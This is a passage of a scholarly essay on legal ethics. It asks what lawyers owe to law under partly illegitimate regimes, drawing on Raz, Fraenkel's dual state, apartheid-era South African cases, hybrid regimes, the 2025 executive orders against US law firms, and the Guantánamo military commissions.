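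The strongest case for the lie rests on how the law treats this client. White couples in the same county break the statute without risk, so her neighbours have imposed on her a burden they do not carry. She might add that she has known the whole criminal process, including the oath, only as a means of humiliation. But the unequal treatment concerns the fornication charge and would not entitle her to lie about a car accident. If she can make that distinction, she already accepts that the rule against perjury has a claim on her apart from this prosecution. Raz also thinks that people who identify with their community can acquire a duty to respect its law, much as friends acquire duties of loyalty, though nobody is obliged to identify with it. The client has little reason to do so, but her lawyer, who chose to practise in these courts, may well identify with the community.

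Whether legitimacy comes in degrees can also change the answer. Suppose that W is again 10 and that the harm of a conviction gives the lawyer a reason of weight 6 to present the story. In an honest court the perjury rule might have a legitimacy of 0.9, so the duty weighs 9 and she may not present it. If the judge often indulges the prosecutor, the rule's legitimacy might fall to 0.5. On the graded form, the duty's weight would then be 5, less than the opposing reason's 6, so she could present the story, though she would still wrong the court to some extent. On an all-or-nothing form with a cut-off at 0.4, the duty would keep its full weight of 10 and she would have to refuse. Nobody could justify figures this precise, which is a reason not to let a decision about perjury depend on them.

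### More judgments, more disagreement

Wendel would object that partial legitimacy multiplies the disagreements that law was meant to settle. A threshold requires one contested judgment about a country, whereas judging legitimacy in parts could require one for every statute, office and client. Raz's own theory has a related problem, because it requires that people be able to know whether an authority is legitimate, and Placani (2021) gives reasons to doubt that they can.

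People who accept a general duty to obey the law can still make mistakes, however. In *The Authority of Law in the Predicament of Contemporary Social Theory*, Finnis uses the example of farmers who pollute a river. As Raz recounts it, the farmers may wrongly deny that they have a duty to stop, so they will do better by accepting a duty to obey the law. Raz replies that lawmakers make mistakes too. Farmers who obey without question may spare the river, but the same habit might lead people to mistreat pensioners or the mentally ill when the law is wrong about them. He thinks human bias is sometimes a reason to defer to the law and sometimes a reason to refuse, depending on the subject and the people involved.

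A judgment about one law can also be easier to check than a judgment about a country. People who disagree about sex outside marriage can read the county's court records and see who the defendants were. In 1992 West Virginia's highest court used a test of this kind when it held that a criminal statute can become void through disuse. The statute must forbid something that is not wrong in itself, people must have broken it openly and widely for a long time, and officials must have had a conspicuous policy of not enforcing it. Judges may argue over the first condition, but the other two are largely matters of record. The test might not protect Simon's client, because her prosecutor does bring cases, but it shows that people can judge a single law without a complete theory of justice.

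### Laws that depend on one another

Another objection is that laws form a system, so they do not have separate standings. Finnis says the law presents itself as a seamless web, from which people may not pick and choose. Raz agrees that it does, but denies that people must therefore accept it on those terms. Anyone who assumes that they must is already assuming the general duty to obey that Finnis was trying to establish.

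Raz's reply is correct as far as it goes, but laws do depend on one another, however they are presented. A law of sale is worth little if courts cannot find out who broke a contract, and they cannot do that if witnesses lie freely. When American courts find one clause of a statute unconstitutional, they ask whether the rest can work without it, and often keep the rest. A lawyer can ask the same question about the two laws in Simon's case. Almost all other laws would work less well without the perjury rule, but hardly any would work less well without the fornication statute.

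This gives her a reason not to judge each application of the perjury rule separately. Jurors have to decide whether to believe a witness without knowing what the defence lawyer privately thinks of the prosecution. Suppose several lawyers in the county present the same false story that a client was in another state, and people begin to suspect it. The next woman the prosecutor charges may really have been in another state, and the jury will not believe her. Even Simon would have her count this harm, since it is specific and fairly easy to foresee. It shows why the perjury rule should keep its force even where one of the laws it helps to enforce has lost force, though it does not prove that the lie is wrong in every case, since a single lawyer might keep it secret.

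### Lawyers as judges of their clients' laws

Lawyers may also tend to judge a rule illegitimate because it hurts their client. A polluter's lawyer might conclude that industry had no proper hearing on the emissions rule, and a landlord's lawyer might conclude that tenants captured the housing committee. Partial legitimacy makes this easier than a threshold view does, since the lawyer has to reject only the rule that hurts her client.

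The most useful protection is to require a finding that the lawyer would have to accept for other clients too. If the committee was captured, its rules don't bind her, whether they favour landlords or tenants. As with capture, she should also rely on facts her opponent could check, such as the dates of a hearing or the list of people charged. In Simon's case, the evidence against the fornication statute would probably meet these requirements, but the evidence against the court might be only the lawyer's expectation that she will lose.

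It also matters who makes the judgment. A court that strikes down a statute gives reasons, and a higher court can correct it. Simon points out that jurors in some states have authority to acquit a defendant despite the law, and that this authority was meant to give them a share in legal judgment. Such an acquittal would free the client without anyone lying. Courts and juries are better placed than a lawyer to decide that a law has lost its claim to fidelity, though they may decide too late. Virginia's supreme court did not strike down the state's fornication statute until 2005.

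Simon asks lawyers to rely on reasons they can defend by legal authority and public values, not on private notions of justice. He wants regulators to hold them to a standard of reasonable care, as they already do when a lawyer harms a client. He also thinks that the legal profession is too closed to outside review, and that the best systems in other professions combine broad judgment with transparent audits. This is a good answer to the worry about self-serving lawyers when the lawyer acts openly, for example by asking a court to declare the statute dead. It does not work for the false story, because regulators could review the lawyer's decision only if they knew that the testimony was false, and the acquittal depends on nobody finding out.

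## Hybrid regimes and dual states

Some governments let the ordinary courts decide private disputes honestly, such as who pays for a leaking roof, but deal with their political opponents by other means. A lawyer who judges such a legal order part by part will find that the rulers have already divided it. But they drew the boundary for their own convenience, and they can move it after she has relied on it.

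### Tilted elections and law on sufferance

A hybrid regime combines working elections or courts with systematic abuse of them by those in power. Steven Levitsky and Lucan Way described the best-known kind in *Competitive Authoritarianism* (2010). In the regimes they studied, elections are the main way to gain power, and opposition parties campaign openly and sometimes win. But the competition is unfair because the governing party spends public money on its own campaign, controls most of the broadcasters, and has allies in the courts, the tax office and the election commission. They counted 35 such regimes in the early 1990s, including Alberto Fujimori's Peru and Slobodan Milošević's Serbia. Hungary under Orbán also fits the description.

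Hybrid regimes often use law to tilt political competition in their own favor. Tax inspectors may audit a businessman who gave money to the opposition but leave the governing party's donors alone. If he did underpay, a judge who looks only at his file will find nothing wrong with the audit. His lawyer can see the abuse only by comparing his case with those of the donors who were not audited.

Levitsky and Way's term describes how a government keeps power. *The Dual State* (1941), by the German lawyer Ernst Fraenkel, describes a country where law binds officials only as long as they find it convenient. Fraenkel divided Nazi Germany into a "normative state", made up of the law and courts that had survived from the Weimar Republic and the newer statutes those courts applied, and a "prerogative state", the apparatus of the Nazi Party, where Hitler's will, as his officials interpreted it, was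 the highest authority. A judge would normally apply the civil code to a dispute over a load of flour, but the code no longer mattered if officials decided that the party had an interest in the flour. A Prussian statute of February 1936 barred the administrative courts from reviewing the Gestapo's actions.

A country can hold elections that favor the incumbent without being a dual state. A government that harasses its opponents with tax audits may still pay when a court rules for one of them, and a dual state need not hold competitive elections. Dyzenhaus thinks the dual state has become something like a reality again, and cites Cora Chan's 2022 study of the Chinese and Hong Kong legal orders.

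### The switchman

Fraenkel knew the boundary from his own work. He was Jewish and a socialist, but the Nazis let him go on practising law in Berlin because he had fought in the First World War. He did so from 1933 to 1938 and then emigrated to the United States. In a preface of 1974, which Dyzenhaus quotes, he recalled telling friends that he worked as a "switchman", the railway worker who directs trains from one track to another. He tried to make sure that the normative state, not the prerogative state, dealt with his client's case. Colleagues he trusted told him that they too had worked to have their clients "punished in a court of law".

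In Nazi Berlin, a defence lawyer could sometimes help her client most by trying to have him sent to prison, which would be a betrayal in most countries, because a prison sentence had a fixed length and Gestapo custody did not. Even this was uncertain, since the Gestapo sometimes rearrested people on the day they finished their sentences.

The normative state shrank as party officials intervened more often, and judges helped to shrink it. A judge who expected the party to overrule him could avoid that by deciding as the party would have. In one of Fraenkel's examples, the police restricted Catholic youth groups under the emergency decree that followed the Reichstag fire of February 1933, although the decree's stated purpose was defence against communist violence. In 1935 a Berlin appeal court upheld the restrictions, reasoning that public signs of religious division weakened the nation and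 so helped the communists indirectly. After that ruling, the police had no need to take such cases away from the judges.

A lawyer therefore could not tell from a court's name, its procedure or the tone of its opinions whether it belonged to the normative state. Many judges went on writing in ordinary doctrinal language. Some may have thought they were saving what they could by making concessions, since a court that rarely annoyed the party was more likely to keep its cases. But each concession gave defendants less reason to want their cases heard there.

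### Four kinds of state

Dyzenhaus compares the dual state with three other "ideal types", simplified models that real countries resemble more or less closely. The four types differ in how much a lawyer can do for someone the state oppresses.

In a Rule-of-Law State, officials answer to the ordinary courts for everything they do, roughly as Fuller's principles require, so a lawyer can challenge any official act. An Apartheid State has the same general law for everyone but makes vast exceptions for the people it treats as inferior. Lawyers there can use the general law to challenge the exceptions. John Dugard, a South African human rights scholar, pointed out in the 1980s that judges still had to read the apartheid statutes in light of the common law, which required fair hearings and reasonable regulations.

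This sometimes worked. Mehlolo Rikhoto, the Johannesburg factory worker, sought an exception for people who had spent ten years with one employer. Officials said his ten years were not continuous because he had gone home each year to sign a new contract. South Africa's highest court ruled for him in 1983. Parliament then narrowed the benefit by making it harder for workers in his position to bring their families to town.

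A Parallel State governs two populations under two legal orders. Dyzenhaus's example is Israel and the Occupied Territories. The military makes law for Palestinians in the territories, and Israel's Supreme Court uses administrative law to review what the military does. The court has required more procedural safeguards than the military wanted, but it usually defers on matters of security. When a Palestinian is in conflict with a settler, the court treats the settler's claims as constitutional rights and the Palestinian's only as protected interests. Lawyers still achieve something, often by negotiating settlements while a ruling is pending. Officials have reason to act more lawfully than they otherwise would, because they want to avoid a public judgment against them. The German judges had the opposite incentive, and bent the law so that the party would not correct them.

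A lawyer in a Dual State can do little more than Fraenkel did. Once officials had moved his client out of the normative state, Fraenkel had no rule to cite, and nobody was obliged to hear him.

Dyzenhaus argues from these cases that a state governing by law needs officials who interpret and apply general rules, and that these rules give the people under them a basis for legal argument. If the state also uses law to make some of those people inferior, that law conflicts with the general rules. The state must then resolve the conflict by legal means, turn into another kind of state, or stop governing those people by law. South Africa moved toward two of these outcomes at once by setting up the homelands as separate legal orders and passing security laws that let an officer detain someone indefinitely on his own opinion, without access to a lawyer or a court.

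In the United States, such a conflict ended in civil war. Dyzenhaus compares the slave owner's power to that of the prerogative state, except that private people held it and the law had granted it to them. After *Somerset*, abolitionist lawyers argued that slavery had no legal force unless a statute supported it. Northern states passed "personal liberty" laws to give people who had escaped from the South the procedural rights of free persons. The South answered with the federal Fugitive Slave Act of 1850, which denied them habeas corpus, the right to have a court examine their detention. Dyzenhaus accepts that courts cannot finally decide who belongs to a political community.

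His claim is hard to refute, partly because if lawyers in some country found nothing in its law to use for their clients, he could reply that those clients were living under prerogative rather than law. The South African security laws give the claim some independent support, because the government used them to shut out courts and lawyers, which suggests that both had been hindering it. But a useful rule about hearings is no reason to respect the statute it obstructs. Rikhoto's lawyers owed the court an honest account of his employment history, but they could owe that without owing any loyalty to the law that made his years of employment matter.

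### Orderly private law beside murder

Shklar cited Fraenkel's book in her case against Fuller's principles and drew a darker conclusion from it. She wrote that an orderly system of private law "can legitimize a persecutive war state" in the eyes of the officials who maintain it and the clients they serve. German lawyers were ready to ignore the new police and the extermination camps as long as their own part of the law kept its form.

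Dyzenhaus replies that the same book supports Fuller. He argues that people whom officials moved into the prerogative state stopped being legal subjects, so their murder shows what happens without law rather than what law permits. Shklar herself had come close to this view in *Legalism* (1964), where she called Nazism an "actively anti-legalistic ideology" and thought some regimes incompatible with stable rules of any kind.

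The reply succeeds as a defence of Fuller, but it doesn't answer the part of Shklar's objection that matters most to a lawyer. She was describing what the orderly part of the law did for the people who worked in it. Fraenkel thought German business needed predictable contracts and property. A commercial lawyer in Hamburg could therefore have plenty of work, honest opponents and a judge who knew the civil code, all of which made it easier to believe that the country still had the rule of law. This was false even in private law, because judges were withdrawing its protection from Jews, as Gross shows, but a lawyer with no Jewish clients left might never see such a ruling.

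Shklar argues more broadly in *The Faces of Injustice* (1990) that most injustice happens inside working legal systems in normal times. If so, a lawyer cannot treat the proper handling of her own cases as evidence that other people's cases are handled properly.

### A load of flour and a leaflet

Hybrid regimes and dual states call for different accounts of a lawyer's duty of fidelity to law. Neither is as simple as saying that the lawyer owes fidelity in commercial cases and none in political ones.

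Suppose a baker in Berlin sues a miller over spoiled flour in 1937, and neither has any connection with the Nazi Party. The civil code is older than the regime, and the judge applies it honestly. The baker's lawyer clearly should not forge a receipt, because the miller is relying on the code too. But the judge decides the case only because no official has taken an interest in it. An ordinary arbitrator's award binds if he took no bribe, even though he could have taken one. This judge is more like an arbitrator whose employer may rewrite any award and has not read this one. The parties have had a fair hearing, but they had no secure right to one. The baker's lawyer therefore seems to owe the truth to the miller and the judge, but nothing to the government that has left them alone. If the miller had a friend in the party and called him to intervene, her duty to the proceedings would change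 too, because the judge would no longer be deciding the case.

In a competitive authoritarian regime, the same lawyer usually owes the law more fidelity. A minister may pressure a judge, but he has to do it secretly and sometimes fails. The baker has an enforceable right to the ruling, and the contract law came from a parliament whose opposition could at least speak and campaign. His lawyer has most of the usual reasons to read the contract law in good faith, even if she owes no fidelity to the electoral law.

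A lawyer still has some duties to the law in political cases. An opposition donor who underpaid his tax still owes the money, since other people pay under the same rules and use the same roads. His lawyer can argue that the inspectors chose him for his politics, and she need not defer to their choice. But the tax code is still defensible when officials use it against an opponent, so she may not hide his ledgers. The charge against the printer of an anti-Nazi leaflet in Berlin, by contrast, rests on no defensible rule. If the Gestapo asks his lawyer where he is hiding, fidelity to law gives her no reason to tell them. She would still have to be careful about lying to the judge who she wants to hear his case, because that court is the only protection she can offer him.

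### Whether honest work lends credit to the rest

Cameron's charge that commercial lawyers helped to legitimate apartheid applies even more strongly to lawyers who appear against the government. Michael Sfard, an Israeli lawyer who represents Palestinians, worries about this in *The Wall and the Gate* (2018), which Dyzenhaus discusses. If Sfard loses, the ruling makes the occupation look lawful, and if he wins, the government can cite his victory as proof that it respects the rule of law. He has wondered whether such lawyers do more harm than good, but he finds he cannot stop because people in trouble keep asking him for help.

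Dugard had answered a similar worry in South Africa. He conceded that liberal judges lent the government legitimacy, but added that barristers and law professors did too, and that no clear moral line separated the three groups. He thought the benefits of their work outweighed this harm, because the victims of apartheid would otherwise have nobody to represent them and a tradition of honest law might be useful to a later government.

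How much legitimacy working courts give a regime probably depends on what the regime wants from them. South Africa's government wanted to appear lawful, to its own white voters among others, so independent judges were useful to it. The Gestapo did not need Fraenkel to think well of the labour courts. The argument that clients need lawyers also justifies some lawyers' work better than others'. It covers Sfard and Fraenkel, who had clients in danger. It gives less support to the Hamburg commercial lawyer, who contributes to the effect Shklar described and whose clients would quickly find someone else if she retired.

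Dyzenhaus goes further than Dugard. He thinks that a lawyer who opposes an unjust regime in court can make its legal order more legitimate, because her work depends on resources that the law really does contain. Most people would say that she may make the regime seem more legitimate without making it so. Dyzenhaus is partly right, since a court that ruled for Rikhoto deserved more respect than one that would have refused to hear him. But the respect belongs to that court and to the rules it applied fairly. It would be odd if Rikhoto's success gave his neighbours a reason to respect the parliament that had denied all of them the vote.

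### A decline without a last day

A dual state usually develops through years of small changes, each with a respectable precedent. A lawyer who asks after each change whether it has ended her duty of fidelity may reasonably answer no every time, and still be answering no when there is little left for her to be faithful to.

In an episode of the Knight First Amendment Institute's podcast *Lawyering Without Law* recorded before Orbán's defeat in April 2026, Scheppele explained why this suits an elected autocrat. Such a leader, she said, has two kinds of followers. Some support his programme and would do what he wanted anyway. Others dislike a new law but obey it because an elected government made it by a proper process. Every democracy needs many people of the second kind, and Wendel hopes lawyers will be among them. Because they cooperate, a government can dismantle democratic institutions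 with far less force.

This charge against fidelity to law is serious but only partial. A lawyer's fidelity obstructs a government that breaks the law, as Reuveni's candour in court did, but it does little against a government that changes the law first. Scheppele adds that American lawyers swear an oath to the Constitution but learn what it means from the Supreme Court, so they have no way to tell the Constitution from the decisions of a captured court. She says that a small group of the American lawyers she knows, mostly people with experience abroad, believes the government is trying to replace the constitutional order. The rest, she says, lose in the Supreme Court, prepare the next case and assume that all the judges are "still doing law".

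The step-by-step question goes wrong because it concerns only the latest change. A lawyer can instead compare today's courts with those of a fixed earlier date by asking who appoints the judges, how often the government loses in court, and whether it obeys rulings against it. This comparison won't identify the day on which the duty ended. On the graded form of partial legitimacy, there may be no such day, because the duty to a given law can weaken with each change until hardly anything is left. A threshold view implies that there was such a day, but a lawyer might learn of it only years later.

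The comparison is harder for her because she has already accepted thirty changes, and objecting to the next one may mean admitting that she should have objected to some of the earlier ones. The German judges who ruled as the party wished presumably began with small concessions too.

Other lawyers can help her see it. Scheppele reports that the bar in Hungary and Russia gave in, whereas Polish lawyers marched in their robes, and hundreds escorted the president of the Supreme Court to work after the government tried to remove her. Scheppele says the responses differed because Hungary came first, when nobody recognised the pattern, and because Poland had the support of bar associations from across the European Union, whose members could see from outside what was happening. By her account, the large international firms did not help, because they handed their cases to local lawyers and closed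 their offices.

### The orders against American law firms

Some writers think the United States is becoming a dual state. Porter (2025) argues in *The Strong Unitary Executive Theory Problem* that the Trump administration is creating a domain where law does not apply by pardoning insurrectionists and purging career lawyers and inspectors general. In *All the King's Lawyers*, Aviel (2026) applies Fraenkel's distinction between the normative and prerogative states to the president's orders against law firms.

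In the spring of 2025, Trump issued one memorandum and five executive orders against six law firms. *Fealty Oaths*, a study of the court records, calls them unique in the history of the American bar because they recited personal grievances and openly retaliated for legal work Trump disliked. They were meant to strip the firms' lawyers of security clearances, keep them out of federal buildings and cancel government contracts, according to States United's *Perkins Coie LLP v. U.S. Department of Justice*. Perkins Coie, Jenner & Block, WilmerHale and Susman Godfrey sued, and each won in the district court. In WilmerHale's case, the judge found retaliation that violated the First and Fifth Amendments, according to University of Wisconsin Law School's *Federal Court Overturns Trump Executive Order Targeting WilmerHale*. The Justice Department told the appeals court on 2 March 2026 that it would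 drop its appeals, then reversed that decision within 24 hours, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump DOJ Fights to Revive Big Law Orders After Reversal*.

Three appeal judges heard the case on 14 May 2026. Curriden (2026), in *DOJ, Four Law Firms Clash at D.C. Court of Appeals*, reports that a government lawyer told them that no court could review the president's security clearance decisions, even if he denied clearances to all Catholics or all Jews. The same judges heard the case of Mark Zaid, who represents whistleblowers and lost his own clearance. In December 2025 the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia (2025) had ruled for him. It found that the government had cancelled his clearance in retribution for his work and without the process other people receive, and had hardly disputed that motive. The government relied mainly on *Department of the Navy v. Egan*, a 1988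 decision in which the Supreme Court called clearance decisions a judgment "committed by law" to the executive.

Those three words mark a difference from Fraenkel's Berlin. The president's discretion over clearances, however wide, comes from law, and a court or Congress can limit it, much as legislatures could limit the power they had given to slave owners. The firms sued four times and won each time, which nobody could have done against the Gestapo. Their lawyers argued in open court that the orders were unconstitutional. Fidelity to law allows that argument, so they did not need to claim that any duty had lapsed.

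The comparison is stronger for the nine firms that settled with the administration, which included Paul Weiss and Skadden Arps, as the Reuters reporter Scarcella notes. The district judges' rulings protected the firms that had sued but did not undo the settlements other firms had already made. The firms faced a collective action problem, since all of them would have been safer if all had refused, but each had reason to fear losing clients if it refused while its competitors settled. A firm that turns down a case because it might anger the president resembles the German judge who decided as the party would have wished, since nobody has to overrule either of them. However, Law360's *Boutique Firms Emerge As Trump Admin's 'Achilles' Heel'* reports that small firms, which fear retribution less, are taking on a disproportionate share of cases against the administration.

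### What legal experts agree on

For *Erosion of the rule of law in Trump’s second term* (2026), Bright Line Watch and a project at UCLA's law school surveyed 21 federal judges, 113 elite lawyers and 193 law professors between 19 February and 6 March 2026. Respondents rated the rule of law in the United States lower than at any of the earlier dates they were asked about, going back to 2015. Nearly one in five of the elite lawyers said that fear of the government had often affected which clients their firms took on.

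These averages mostly reflect the views of those the survey calls legal liberals, who made up about 87 per cent of the experts and think the Supreme Court should interpret the Constitution by its present meaning. Only 34 people were legal conservatives, who prefer its original meaning, and they rated the rule of law about as highly as in 2015. One conservative professor thought Joe Biden's administration had been the greatest threat to the rule of law in American history. Bright Line Watch warns that its respondents may not be typical of their professions, and it could do little to check this because it kept them anonymous.

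The experts also rated three imaginary countries with strong, partial, and little or no rule of law. The descriptions covered details like how judges get their posts and whether prosecutors take political orders. Conservatives and liberals rated these countries similarly, but conservatives placed the United States nearest the strong country and liberals placed it nearest the partial one. These lawyers seem to share a standard but disagree about whether their own country meets it, whereas Wendel feared that people who disagree about everything else would also disagree about what makes a legal order fair.

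The liberals and conservatives differed less about some particular facts. More than nine in ten experts thought politics had motivated the prosecutions of Letitia James, New York's attorney general, and James Comey, a former FBI director, a share too large to come from the liberals alone. Majorities in both camps said Congress was failing to limit the president. But only one expert in five thought the government still deserved the "presumption of regularity", under which courts assume that officials act lawfully and in good faith, whereas a narrow majority of the conservatives thought it did. Answering that question requires judging the government as a whole, much as applying a threshold view does. The survey included only 34 conservatives, so where the two camps seemed to agree, there may have been differences too small to detect.

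## What a lawyer may do once the duty has lapsed

A lawyer who concludes that she owes a law no fidelity still advises clients and appears before judges. Nelson Mandela was in this position when he practised law in Johannesburg in the 1950s. Dyzenhaus's *With the benefit of hindsight* retells a case from Mandela's memoirs in which an official had classified a Second World War veteran as African. The man was Coloured by the government's own rules, and so did not have to carry a pass. Mandela did not recognise the principles of the Population Registration Act, which sorted people by race, but he took the case and argued that his client was Coloured under the Act. The magistrate had no interest in Mandela's evidence and ruled for the man because of the slope of his shoulders.

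When the duty of fidelity to law lapses, lawyers still have other reasons to do much of what it required. Mandela owed no fidelity to an Act passed by a parliament he could not vote for, but he still had to read it correctly because his client's freedom to walk around Johannesburg depended on it.

### Which duties survive

The duties to obey a law and not to help clients break it mostly disappear when the duty of fidelity lapses. Suppose the factory worker whom the police arrested in 1962 for staying in Johannesburg without permission asks his lawyer whether he should leave town. She no longer has a duty to advise him to comply with the urban areas law, but she must warn him of the danger of staying, because he relies on her to know what the police will do if they find him again.

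Loyalty to the client is harder to explain on Wendel's account, because he derives a lawyer's power to act for a client from the client's legal entitlements. Those entitlements might seem to give the lawyer no reason for loyalty if the law has no claim to respect. She still has a reason to stand by the worker, because he told her his secrets and stopped looking for other help when she promised to defend him, and promises like that bind people who aren't lawyers too.

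When the duty lapses, a lawyer can have less moral freedom than before, because she loses an excuse. In a working democracy, a lawyer who evicts a tenant can say that the law gave the landlord the right to the flat and that it was not her place to decide who deserved it. A lawyer who used South Africa's Group Areas Act, which divided towns by race, to evict an Indian family did not have this excuse. She was as responsible for the eviction as if she had changed the locks herself.

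Whether a lawyer must still be honest with a court depends partly on the judge, since an honest judge is still entitled to the truth. It also depends on how her dishonesty could affect other lawyers' clients. If a judge discovers that one opponent of the government has forged a work permit, he will be more suspicious of the next permit, which may be genuine. This is a reason to be truthful even to a judge who deserves no loyalty, though it is a weak reason if he never believes such clients anyway.

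The ordinary duties not to harm people never came from the legal order, so they still apply in full. The worker's lawyer may not save him by getting a witness to say falsely that his neighbour is the man the police want. If she persuades a court clerk to lose the file, she has to consider that the clerk may go to prison for it.

### Reading an illegitimate law accurately

Because Luban separates interpretive fidelity from loyalty, he can say that a lawyer should read a law correctly even if she owes it nothing. Accuracy may even matter more in an illegitimate system than in a legitimate one. *To Resign or Not to Resign* (Ellmann 1997) describes a South African case that shows why. A magistrate had convicted Govender, a woman of Indian descent, of living in an area reserved for white people and had ordered her eviction, as magistrates automatically did after every such conviction. In 1982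 Richard Goldstone, a judge who opposed apartheid, pointed out that the Group Areas Act said a court "may" order an eviction. Parliament had changed the word from "shall" in 1966, but judges and lawyers had apparently failed to notice for sixteen years.

Goldstone told magistrates to inquire fully before they evicted anyone, and said they might need to consider personal hardship and whether the family had anywhere else to live. Lawyers came to read the case as forbidding evictions where no other housing was available. Very little was available, and prosecutions under the Act stopped in Johannesburg.

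In a country where Govender could vote, she could have complained to a member of parliament, or a newspaper might have taken up her case. Under apartheid she had few protections apart from the words of the statute, and the officials who applied it had no reason to look for limits on their power. A lawyer who despised the Act too much to read it closely would have missed the one word that could help her client.

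A client also has to know how officials behave in practice. Fraenkel's clients in Berlin needed to know that the Gestapo might detain them even after an acquittal, whatever the criminal code said. To advise clients accurately in such a country, a lawyer has to describe both the law and the likelihood that officials will ignore it.

Accuracy doesn't require a lawyer to volunteer everything she knows. The American duty to disclose a binding precedent that hurts her client helps courts apply the law correctly. It is hard to see why that duty should bind her when applying the law correctly means evicting a family because of their race. But if Govender's lawyer had told Goldstone that the statute said "may" when it still said "shall", he could have caught her by checking the statute, and Govender would have lost a sympathetic judge.

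### Arguing within the system

Once the duty has lapsed, a lawyer can argue within the system, refuse a particular task, resign, disobey openly or subvert the law in secret. Each option departs further than the last from what the regime expects of her. It makes sense to consider them in this order because a legal argument usually endangers fewer people than a forged document, and others can see and correct it. The later options are not more disloyal, since she no longer owes the regime obedience.

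Lahav (2010), in *Portraits of Resistance*, studies American lawyers who appeared before tribunals they thought unjust, and distinguishes several strategies. Lawyers can boycott a tribunal together or individually refuse to take part. If they take part, they can use the tribunal's own rules against it, make a record for a higher court, or appeal to public opinion.

Her first study concerns the lawyers who defended Martin Luther King and other civil rights leaders in Alabama. In April 1963, King's organisation wanted to march against segregation in Birmingham on Good Friday. Eugene "Bull" Connor, a segregationist city official, refused a permit, and a judge then issued an order against the march at the city's request, without hearing from the organisers. Norman Amaker, a lawyer from the NAACP, the main civil rights organisation, told them that they could be convicted for violating the order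 even if it was unconstitutional, that the decision was theirs, and that he would defend whatever they decided. They marched, and the same judge tried King for contempt.

King's lawyers expected to lose, but they argued the case as if the judge might be fair, because they needed a record for the federal courts. They also decided not to attack the Alabama courts in public, because doing so would have drawn attention away from segregation. The judge convicted King. In 1967 the Supreme Court upheld the conviction on the ground that the marchers should have challenged the order before they disobeyed it. Two years later, in a separate case, it held that the city's permit law was unconstitutional.

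The case shows that a lawyer can do everything properly and still lose to a procedural rule. Lahav adds that an adversarial trial needs two sides, so a lawyer who appears before an unjust tribunal helps it hold one. But King had chosen to fight segregation in the streets and wanted his lawyers to support him in court. By staying away, they would have put their own view of the Alabama courts ahead of his plan.

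A lawyer arguing within a system can also use its procedures to slow it down. The Fugitive Slave Act of 1850 barred the accused person from testifying and paid the official ten dollars for sending someone south but only five for letting him go. Farbman (2019), in *Resistance Lawyering*, describes how abolitionist lawyers who thought the Act illegitimate used the few procedures it allowed to frustrate it. Modern criminal defendants could do something similar by all refusing plea bargains, since the courts could not hold that many trials. Jessica Bulman-Pozen and David Pozen call this kind of protest "uncivil obedience". Markovits (2016), in *Civility, Rule-Following, and the Authority of Law*, replies that it isn't uncivil, because even a legitimate state may ask its citizens only to follow the law, not to spare it inconvenience. An illegitimate state can hardly ask for more. But a defendant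 who refuses a plea bargain may get a much longer sentence, and his lawyer has no right to commit him to a campaign.

### Refusing to take part

Lahav's second study concerns the military commissions at Guantánamo Bay, which the US government set up after the September 11 attacks to try foreign detainees. In August 2003 the National Association of Criminal Defense Lawyers declared in *Regarding Participation in Military Tribunals* that it was unethical to defend anyone there under the existing rules, which severely limited defence lawyers and denied them confidentiality with their clients. The association had grounds for suspicion, since a former chief prosecutor later reported that the Defense Department's top lawyer had told him, "We can't have acquittals!"

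In March 2007 the judge in the case of David Hicks, an Australian detainee, told his civilian lawyer, Joshua Dratel, to sign a statement accepting any rules the commission might make in future. Dratel said he could not sign a "blank check on my ethical obligations", and the judge disqualified him. Hicks still had a military lawyer. A few days later he pleaded guilty, and went home to serve a nine-month sentence.

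Dratel's refusal was justified, because nobody can promise to follow rules that don't exist yet and also promise a client a proper defence. But it meant Hicks lost a lawyer just before his trial. When refusing harms the client like this, a lawyer needs a stronger reason than her own discomfort and, where possible, the client's agreement.

David Frakt had that agreement. In 2008 his client, Ali Hamza al-Bahlul, a former aide to Osama bin Laden, decided to boycott his trial, and Frakt told the court that he would join him by "standing mute at the table", according to ABA Journal's *Military Defense Lawyer Joins Client in Gitmo Trial Boycott*. The commission sentenced al-Bahlul to life in prison. In 2014 a federal appeals court threw out two of his three convictions but kept the third. Because he had not raised his main objection at trial, the court judged it by a standard that is hard to meet.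 The silence had therefore damaged the kind of record that King's lawyers had worked hard to make.

A collective boycott could achieve more than an individual refusal, since a tribunal with no defence lawyers would look like a sham. But it works only if nearly everyone joins, and the military can order its own lawyers to appear. Salim Hamdan's military lawyer instead stayed in the system and helped to challenge it in the federal courts. In 2006 the Supreme Court ruled that the military commissions, as the president had set them up, were unlawful. Congress soon authorised new commissions, so neither strategy ended them.

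A lawyer who refuses to take part may also be punished. In 2017 the head of the Guantánamo defence lawyers, General John Baker, released the civilian lawyers from one case after a dispute over possible spying on their meetings with the client. ABA Journal's *Legal ethics questions and accusations of spying on the defense* reports that when he would not reverse the decision, the judge convicted him of contempt without letting him speak and sentenced him to 21 days' confinement in his quarters. A superior suspended the sentence within three days, but a lawyer in a harsher system could not expect that.

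### The dispute over resignation

South African lawyers argued in the 1980s over whether refusing particular tasks was enough. Wacks (2024), in *Complicity or Complacency?*, restates the case he made in 1984 for the resignation of judges who opposed apartheid. Following Dworkin, he held that a judge faced with an unclear statute must apply the principles that best fit the law as a whole. He thought that in South Africa those were by then the principles of white supremacy. A judge who could not accept this could protest, lie about the law or resign. Wacks doubted that protests would achieve anything, and parliament had taken so much power from the courts that a judge had few chances to do good by lying. He concluded that she should resign. He compares a judge who stays to a man who agrees to referee a dog fight and cannot excuse himself by saying that the cruelty upsets him.

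John Dugard disagreed about what the law contained. Parliament had never told judges to interpret statutes in the spirit of apartheid, so judges could still read them in light of the common law. He said the real liar was the judge who read white supremacy into an unclear statute, since neither the statutes nor the common law recognised that principle. In *The Judiciary In A State Of National Crisis* (1987), he adds that even judges who cannot strike down statutes may seriously obstruct a legislature by reading them narrowly.

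Wacks replied that in most race and security cases the statute left nothing to interpret, and that judges gave liberal rulings in only a few of the rest. This may be true, but counting rulings is a poor measure of what a judge can do, since Goldstone's ruling on one eviction stopped prosecutions in a whole city. It also mattered who the judges were. Ellmann found that for several years in the late 1980s, a small group of judges formed the majority in every state-of-emergency case that reached the highest court, and that they made some very bad decisions. When a new chief justice ended this arrangement, the decisions improved significantly.

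By staying, respected judges probably did make the government look better than it was, since Ellmann cites surveys showing that even Black South Africans gave their legal system some legitimacy. Dugard conceded that large-scale resignations and withdrawals would have had considerable political effect. Yet no sitting judge ever resigned for openly political reasons, and a judge considering it in 1984 had to expect to go alone and to have the government choose her successor. So she seems to have been right to stay, as Ellmann and Dyzenhaus both conclude, provided she could still occasionally give rulings like Goldstone's.

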